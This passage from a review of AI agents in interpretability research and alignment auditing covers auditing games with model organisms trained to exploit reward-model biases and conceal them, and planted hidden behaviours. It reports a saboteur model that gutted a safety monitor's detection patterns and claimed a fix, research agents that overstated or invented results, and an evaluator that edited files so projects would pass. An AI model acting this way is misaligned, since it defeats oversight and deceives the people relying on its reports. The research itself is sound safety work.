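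| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right type | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code runs without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The scores for component types overstate the agents' ability, because an agent that always chose the most common type would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent scored only 0.59 out of 1. Two judge models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues used the lower grade, which agreed well with human ratings.

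To find out where the agents failed, people rated their work on 17 components. The hypotheses from the three proprietary models nearly always followed from the observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. The plans for testing those hypotheses were rated lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. In one case, an agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens. The agent planned to swap the MLP's activations on spam words and switch off one neuron, but neither change could show whether the MLP used information from earlier tokens. The MLP detected each keyword separately.

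GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code runs failed. Agents often got the shape of a matrix wrong or miscounted positions because of the special token at the start of the text. Better software tools might fix many of these errors, even without a more capable model.

Testing hypotheses helped some agents more than others. Without the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 0.83 to 0.69 for Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude, but only from 0.63 to 0.60 for GPT-5.4. This is compatible with Haklay and colleagues' finding that their agent did no better than the one-shot system, because their one-shot system still received patching results, whereas HyVE without the testing stage had no causal evidence.

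Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did, in about 77% of cases, but did worse on the individual components. It changed activations in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it just observed them, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit.

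The last test used a natural model, Llama-3-8B, and a recently published circuit for adding three numbers. The ten components tested included some that looked important through the logit lens but had little effect when changed. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best explanations for the small models, got one right and seven wrong, often because it took a logit-lens reading as proof that a component mattered. Ten components are too few to rank the three AI systems, but the results show that success on the artificial circuits may not carry over to natural models.

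### Agents that search for features

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses agents to study the features of sparse autoencoders. One agent finds features that respond to a category such as French text, and another tests hypotheses about what those features represent.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from repeated experiments than Haklay and colleagues found. Its agent, DAFI, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to describe what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are related. For example, a feature might respond to "kitten" and make "cute" more likely. The input and output descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable, so a label based only on the activating text would have missed the effect of most of these features.

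A language model tests a description of what activates a feature by writing some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentages of each kind that behave as predicted. For example, if 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second did, the score would be 72%. DAFI's first descriptions scored 82.1% and its revised ones scored 91.4%. An earlier agent scored 78.3%. But DAFI is given its scores while it revises, so some of the improvement may come from repeated attempts at the same kind of test.

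Claude Code did slightly better on this measure when it had no spending limit, reaching 94.0% on a smaller sample of 25 features. But it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with 0.76 million for DAFI, and it described the features' effects less well. DAFI can also save lessons from one feature and apply them to others. With these lessons, the share of new features whose explanations passed on all three parts rose from 58% to 92%.

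Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, reversed the task and tested newer models. They gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, and asked each to find the best single feature for it among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote test sentences and saw how strongly the features fired on them. Tan and colleagues then compared the chosen features with ones that human experts had selected, using three scores:

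- **Prominence** compares how highly the two features rank among all features active on relevant text. If the expert's feature has an average rank of 5 and the agent's has 15, the agent scores 50. Equal ranks score 100.
- **Selectivity** is 100 for a feature that ranks every relevant text above every other text, and 0 for one that does no better than chance.
- **Steering** measures how much more the model writes about the concept when the researchers turn the feature up, compared with no change or a random direction.

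| Who chose the feature | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the experts on selectivity but were far behind on steering. Part of that gap comes from the design of the test. The agents could measure only activations, and Tan and colleagues tested steering after the agents had submitted their choices. AxBench showed that a direction can detect a concept well without being good at steering. At least some of the experts' features came from a public list of features for steering.

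The agents' own reports are more informative about their judgement. While searching for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that fired strongly on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature fired on those too, so Claude correctly rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat".

When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model compared matching sentences in three languages, then submitted a feature that fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. The feature it chose fired at 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but it called this response negligible in its report. In both cases the agent ran the right experiment, and a person could have caught the mistake by checking the measurements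 rather than relying on the agent's conclusion.

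## Having AI agents audit a model for hidden goals

In the last section, people told the agents which component to explain or which concept to look for. An auditor instead gets a whole model and has to find out whether anything is wrong with it. To test how well auditors do this, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people or AI agents who don't know about it to investigate. They call the test an auditing game and the flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

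### A model that exploits its graders

The best-known model organism comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). This organism's flaw concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a language model can sometimes score higher by exploiting them than by giving better answers.

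Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained. The model first read invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, while others are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

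If the model also exploits the other five biases, which it has only read about, it has probably learned a general goal of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3 70B, with 46 trained biases and five held out. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made the model exploit the held-out biases more often too, and generalised better than training only on high-scoring answers.

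One of the biases is that reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in the training process, which gives the model a reason to keep the other biases secret. Before its concealment training, the replica told a user that it stated odds alongside percentages because of a reward-model bias, citing the Oxford study. Afterwards, it said that it found the format helpful.

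### Four human teams

In the original game, four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The invented documents describe the biases in plain English, so a team that finds one of these documents learns most of the answer.

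Some methods need no training data. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message, or continue a third-person text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. The original model mentioned reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. Both methods almost always failed on the replica after its concealment training. Results can therefore differ between two versions of the same model organism.

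The replica's creators also found an SAE feature that was active when the model exploited several biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. The feature was also active on the invented documents, although the SAE hadn't been trained on them. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its label might not have made an auditor suspicious. The researchers don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

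### Replacing the teams with agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same challenge to an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, the agent used these tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it.

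A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Bricken and colleagues ran many in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could account for much of the gain, since at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43% of the time. But the system also had to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on a new game.

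Interpretability and data search were the most important tools. However, an SAE helped only if its training data included the invented documents, and agents with an SAE trained on other text failed. An SAE may not learn a feature for a concept that is rare in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspected that the successful SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. That would be a serious limitation in a real audit, where such documents may be extremely rare or not exist.

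### The game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an NLA's descriptions of activations could reveal the goal without those documents. They trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic data, at a layer just before the middle of the model. The NLA began as a copy of the model being audited, as it would for a production model.

The team first tried the NLA on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. They read the activation at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. As the NLA's training progressed, its explanations generally mentioned reward-model biases more often, and some named the Oxford study. Mentions also spiked about halfway through training, and the team could not explain why.

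The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it lacked information about the original game. The agent could always talk to the target and, depending on the condition, could also use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the training data. It had to find the root cause and list as many resulting behaviours as possible. Each run ended when the agent submitted a report.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To succeed, a report had to establish that the target knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, so finding that it put chocolate in recipes wasn't enough. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus agreed with them, then kept the instructions fixed for all runs. They also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the grader in the earlier experiment had undervalued it. The rule seems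 fair, but it helps tools such as the NLA.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Found the root cause in 12–15% of runs, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| All training stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary of the experiment. They aren't comparable with the 13% from 2025, because the agent and its software were different.

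In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and applied the NLA across the reply. Some of the NLA's explanations described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, so it mainly helped them link a behaviour to its cause.

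Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. When Sonnet had access to everything, it mostly searched the data from later training, apparently because it treated later training as the likely source of misalignment. With only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. An ordinary text search is hard to outperform when the data contain a written description of the flaw, but that is probably rare for real flaws.

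The choice of layer also mattered. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, their output often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The team knew to use an earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know this and might have to train NLAs on several layers, which takes a lot of compute.

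It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brought this knowledge out. That is still useful in an audit, since the knowledge came from the model under investigation. But an explanation that mentions the study at a particular token doesn't prove that the organism's activation there encoded it. The difference between layers suggests that the activations contribute something, because an NLA that relied only on its own weights could have mentioned reward models at the later layer too.

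### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing on a single model organism reveals little about which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore made 56 for AuditBench, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model to hide it.

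The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then edited the confessions out of conversations in which the model had admitted to the behaviour, and used the edited replies to train it to conceal the behaviour. One method trained the model to imitate the edited replies, while the other, KTO, also penalised the originals. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on demonstrations, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

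The auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
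| Choosing how the reply begins, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools didn't use the model's internals. In these tools, a second model wrote varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results, so the agent didn't have to think of good inputs itself. The text-completion version found more than 80% of the behaviours in document-trained models, but these tools helped little with models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

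Interpretability tools helped with the easiest models. On document-trained models without KTO, the five tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models without KTO, and they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on both kinds of KTO-trained model.

The interpretability tools did help in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance raised the count to eight, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. Two of the tools that used a second model reached 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, none of the interpretability tools helped. But when the researchers had this model write user messages,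 it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what to test.

### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a judge model decide whether the tool's output revealed the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

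In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, agents never used it, although it was a useful tool. Other tools gave the agents false leads. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target roughly one third as often as agents without them. Many of their questions concerned self-preservation, which Petri had raised but the researchers hadn't planted.

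Even with accurate evidence, the agent didn't always reach the right conclusion. One model wrote code that returned the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. These failures are partly due to poor judgement by the agent, Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so more capable agents may do better.

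*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to avoid much of the search by fine-tuning a limited number of the target's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and replies. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet established how the method compares with other auditing tools.

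### From planted flaws to ordinary ones

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can count how often an auditor misses it, which is impossible when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. But success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour might leave a clearer trace in the activations than a flaw that develops gradually from varied data.

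Results also depend on how researchers planted the flaw. Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the same interpretability method could perform very differently on model organisms trained in different ways. The differences didn't follow a consistent pattern across kinds of organism, interpretability methods or model architectures, but a training technique they call "integrated" often produced organisms that were harder to interpret. A tool's success on one organism is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

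Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to a prompt and measures how each one changes the behaviour. A full investigation costs $1–2. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

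Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs still didn't help agents predict the effects of these edits after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. The results may differ from those in auditing games partly because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a hidden goal. But these tools haven't yet been shown to help agents with ordinary behaviour as they do with some planted flaws. Barez and colleagues consider it an open challenge to adapt the tools so that they clearly benefit agents.

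### Audits before release

Anthropic already uses these methods on models it plans to release. For Claude Opus 4, one agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for worrying behaviour. It found behaviours that the company described in its published assessment, including what it calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In tests, this agent had found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Another agent writes tests for behaviours that researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't.

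People later used NLAs in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Among other things, NLAs helped them find the training data that explained the Russian replies. They used NLAs to form hypotheses about particular transcripts and then looked for other evidence, which is easier than finding an unknown goal from scratch.

Anthropic cites its audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage its work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a lighter version of the procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic and added two harmless ones. Petri, which works only from a model's behaviour, produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

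He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved more than released Claude models do, which made their average scores harder to distinguish from the saboteurs' scores. All three saboteurs would have stood out compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. Bowman found the other two saboteurs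 by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that Petri had rated as bizarre.

He still missed some evidence. When prompted with "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur's completion described a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. None of the saboteurs had received concealment training like that in AuditBench, where stronger concealment made every kind of model harder to audit.

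## Checking automated findings and the risks of relying on them

In the sabotage test, Bowman could check Petri's summaries against the transcripts. Someone who receives an AI-written interpretability report can often go further and repeat the experiments, if they have the code and the model. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent, MechEvalAgent, to do this and compared its verdicts with those of human experts.

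### Thirty research projects, rerun

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code. It checks a project's plan, code, data and report using a list of yes-or-no questions. The questions cover whether the plan, code and conclusions are consistent with each other, whether a rerun gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for other models or data. A fresh session does the rerun without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

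An AI agent had produced 20 of the 30 projects. Ten of these replicated published work, including the IOI circuit, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had produced the other ten projects. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and a "fail" in any run counted as a failure. One of three human experts, who all also co-wrote the study, answered the same questions about each project.

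The agent's verdicts matched the experts' more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 faults the experts found, and 51 they missed. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. The first figure overstates the problem because the checks count code that crashed before the agent fixed it, and blocks of code that the agent copied instead of reusing. The experts often didn't consider the copied code a fault, so some of the 51 extra faults probably have little to do with whether the findings are true. Human-written projects had many faults too. They passed 79% of the checks, while the AI-written ones passed about 75%.

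### From the code to the conclusion

The first check is to rerun the code, because a report may describe experiments that never took place. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an early version of MechEvalAgent, Chenhao Tan (2025) describes agents that claimed to have removed components and measured the effect when their code had not done so. One agent claimed to have validated its circuit, but it had only checked that the components were on the list it started from.

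A rerun can also expose subtler problems. In a project on acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how good its circuit was. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full data and found that the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The agent hadn't exaggerated its result, since the full data gave a higher figure. The human expert missed the discrepancy.

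An evaluator is less reliable when it can't run the code behind a report. When Bai and colleagues gave the evaluator only the report, or let it read the code but not run it, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives a similar example from outside interpretability. An AI assistant answered a question using three retrieved passages, and a judge model missed an error in the answer until it could see the passages too.

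An agent's failure to rebuild an experiment from a written description is only weak evidence against the finding. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, asked ten agent configurations to reproduce published results from 12 research areas. The best one fully succeeded on 13.98% of the 93 tasks. Running the original code removes much of this uncertainty.

A conclusion can be wrong even when the numbers behind it are reproducible. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five papers drafted by AI agents and reproduced the reported numbers every time. The main criticisms concerned interpretation. For example, one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.

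The next check is to compare the stated conclusion with the numbers. In Bai and colleagues' replication of the IOI work, the research agent ran its circuit alone and divided the logit difference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues' circuit had retained 87% of the original difference. The agent's circuit retained −4.2%, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result, as Claude did in Haklay and colleagues' study.

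Such a contradiction seems rare. The published failure rates imply that this was the only one of the 30 projects whose conclusions didn't match its recorded results. Unexplained choices or conclusions and departures from the project's own plan were more common, at 23.3% each.

A reader should also trace each important number to the experiment it came from. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Searching the agent's files for the number would therefore miss nearly all of these errors. A program that traced each number's source was rarely wrong when it approved a claim, but it failed to approve many claims that a person could trace. A number that such a program can't verify needs a closer look, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

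Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes agents that made weak results sound better than they were. One called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positive examples that are flagged, and if half the examples are positive, flagging them by coin toss also scores 0.5. Other agents invented data when a bug blocked the experiment, or accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from an error in their own code.

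### Testing whether the finding holds up

If the numbers support the conclusion, the next step is to test what it predicts on inputs the agent hasn't tried. Tan and colleagues tested the Portuguese features that agents chose in SAEScientist-Bench on eight new Portuguese sentences and twelve other texts. The features chosen by Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna didn't respond at all to a Portuguese passage about rain, but responded to an English warranty statement.

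The most useful new inputs are those for which an explanation and its closest rival predict different results. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* gives the example of a neuron that fires on "patient age 72", which might detect age, medical risk or just large numbers. Testing a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few would distinguish the first two. Testing more patients in their seventies with heart disease wouldn't, because both explanations predict that the neuron will fire.

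MechEvalAgent's test of whether a finding holds in new cases is lenient. The system has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or input, and one success is enough to pass. If the attempts were independent, a pattern that held in only half of all new cases would pass 88% of the time. None of the 20 AI-written projects failed this part of the checklist, but that is little reason to trust them when the test is so easy to pass.

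Repeating an experiment with different random seeds shows how much of the result is luck. A seed fixes a program's random choices, such as which examples it samples. None of the 20 AI-written projects gave adequate error bars or significance tests for its main results, while six of the ten human-written projects did. An agent that tries 20 useless ideas, each with a 5% chance of looking successful, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. A reader who sees only that success can't tell it from a real one, so the agent's report should list every attempt.

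An agent's results can also vary when it repeats the whole investigation. Over three runs of SAEScientist-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna's prominence score had a standard deviation of 14.9, compared with 0.1 for Claude Opus 5. A single investigation by Luna is therefore much less informative than one by Opus. But repeating an investigation doesn't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time, such as using the first 20 examples.

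An impressive result can fail when compared with a simple baseline. In one of Bai and colleagues' open-ended projects, the agent claimed to have found a circuit that recognises unanswerable questions. Removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing randomly chosen components. The human expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

For steering, the usual baseline is a random direction of the same length. Tan and colleagues had a judge model rate how strongly each text expressed the concept, from 0 to 4, and then calculated

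steering score = 100 × (rating with the feature − higher of the two control ratings) / 4

The controls are the unmodified model and the model with the random direction added. If the ratings are 2.5 with the feature, 0.1 for the unmodified model and 0.3 with the random direction, the score is 100 × (2.5 − 0.3)/4 = 55. An untrained network is a better baseline for labels and alignment maps, since both can score well on networks that have learned nothing.

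The last check is to confirm the finding by a second method. When Tan and colleagues amplified the Portuguese features that Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna had chosen, the model being studied wrote no Portuguese on any of six test prompts. Amplifying the feature that GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen made it write fluent Portuguese, and that feature also separated Portuguese from other texts perfectly. But the feature fired so weakly that it scored only 4 out of 100 for prominence on this task. Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, so readers need to know which result a claim depends on. These results support the claim that Sol's feature detects Portuguese, but not that it is the model's main feature for Portuguese.

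### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many reports include a score from a judge model. The score adds little if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors. If they do so independently, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% still do, which is no better than using one model.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve. The problem may therefore grow just as people rely more on AI judges.

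Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for such judgments, and the language models also made nearly all of the errors that the specialised models made confidently. The paper counted a disagreement with human raters as an error, though the raters may sometimes have been wrong.

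These studies concern general tasks, but a similar problem can arise in interpretability. In Haklay and colleagues' experiments, both the agent and its judge could recall parts of the published IOI circuit. If an agent repeated a mistake from the literature, a judge that could recall the same literature might well approve it.

Models also tend to give their own writing higher scores, which is one reason Khan and colleagues kept the lower of two judges' scores. Agreement between these scores and human ratings was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.83 between two human raters. Anyone relying on a judge's scores should compare them with human ratings on a sample of similar work.

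The judge may also be too lenient. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files, against its instructions, so that the project would pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files, but it still tended to resolve unclear cases in the project's favour. The 20 faults that only people found are another reason to keep human reviewers. In one, an agent had presented a value of +0.13 as an average over a whole task when it came from translation alone.

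### Persuasive explanations, and too many of them

Readers may trust a well-written explanation more than its evidence justifies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. It also cites audits in which automated reviewers gave inflated scores to papers written by language models and marked down critical statements and warnings about risk. A report that lists its weaknesses could therefore score worse than an overconfident one.

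There is less direct evidence about human readers of interpretability reports. Barez warns that experts may say they are satisfied with an explanation that hasn't helped them. He proposes planting errors in a model's predictions and counting how many the experts catch with and without the explanation, as well as how many correct predictions it leads them to reject. By this standard, an explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis has failed, however clear it is. The measure would suit NLA explanations well, since these mix true themes with invented details. An interpreting model might also give misleading explanations, so its account shouldn't be the only evidence about the model it studies.

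Agents can produce reports much faster than people can read them. Chenhao Tan argued in 2025 that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing them, and Goodfire's researchers call human verification the main limit on how many experiments their agents can usefully run. If checking each report takes 2.2 hours, one expert would need more than a year of full-time work to check 1,000.

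Goodfire calls the resulting backlog "validation debt". Its researchers consider the debt less serious in research than in software, because an unreviewed experiment doesn't stop people from working on related questions, whereas unreviewed code can become too complicated for anyone to change. Their view is reasonable for exploratory research, but the debt matters much more if someone is about to release a model because an unreviewed report found nothing wrong with it.

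Checking a random sample of an agent's reports helps estimate how reliable the agent is overall. If 10% of its reports were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only 4% of the time. Thirty correct reports are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. Any particular report outside the sample could still be wrong, so people need to check the ones that important decisions depend on.

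### Training a model against the tool

All these checks depend on the interpretability tool still working on the model being studied. It may stop working if developers use its readings to train that model. Suppose a probe detects made-up facts, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by making up fewer facts, or it can keep making them up but represent them in a way the probe doesn't detect.

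Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that simple versions of this kind of training do fail in this way. It describes a related failure with text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Researchers who want a model to learn only the arithmetic could try deleting the pirate direction from every training update, but the model then learns the pirate talk another way.

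When training a model to make up fewer facts, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training can't change the copy's weights, so the trained model can't escape the penalty by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe doesn't detect in the copy's activations. Goodfire reports that the method reduced made-up facts and kept working over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe also kept working on the trained model's own activations. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one behaviour and come from a company that is developing such training methods.

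Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. This would help only if the two sets can fail independently. A probe and an SAE feature that read the same direction would probably fail at the same time. An audit report should state which tools the developers used in training, because a clean result from one of those tools is weaker evidence.

### How much to delegate

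One argument for delegating most of the work to agents comes from Goodfire's researchers, who argue that modern networks are too vast to understand without powerful tools. They hope that more computing power will eventually give developers more understanding. Agents can try many approaches at once, and only one needs to find something. They also know more subjects than any one researcher. For example, one genomics model treated the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA differently from others. A machine-learning specialist might not have recognised these as the three signals that end a protein, but an agent would.

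Goodfire asked an agent to find interesting SAE features in the same genomics model, and it rediscovered one that human researchers had already included in a paper. Goodfire's researchers expect many of the agents' bad habits to disappear as the underlying models improve. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since it now sells a research agent for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

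*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training specialised AI assistants to understand a given model better than any person could. The assistant would learn from a task it can do well only if it knows something about the model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone changes an activation. It would then need to convey what it knows in a form people can use. In the Predictive Concept Decoder, an existing system, one part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts and another answers questions using only that list. Developers could also reward the assistant for making claims that people can test, or for helping people do better at a task.

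Barez wants experts in the model's subject to ask the questions and approve the corrections. In his main example, a doctor asks why a model advised against surgery, learns that it gave too much weight to the patient's age, and asks for a correction. An agent then tries several ways of changing the model, estimates the side effects of each, and presents its choice for approval. Barez wants experts involved because a doctor, for example, may know something about a group of patients that is in neither the training data nor the activations. He also worries that a system trained to predict accurately could produce explanations that sound right without helping anyone notice a mistake. Approval matters because the changes are permanent and their side effects can build up.

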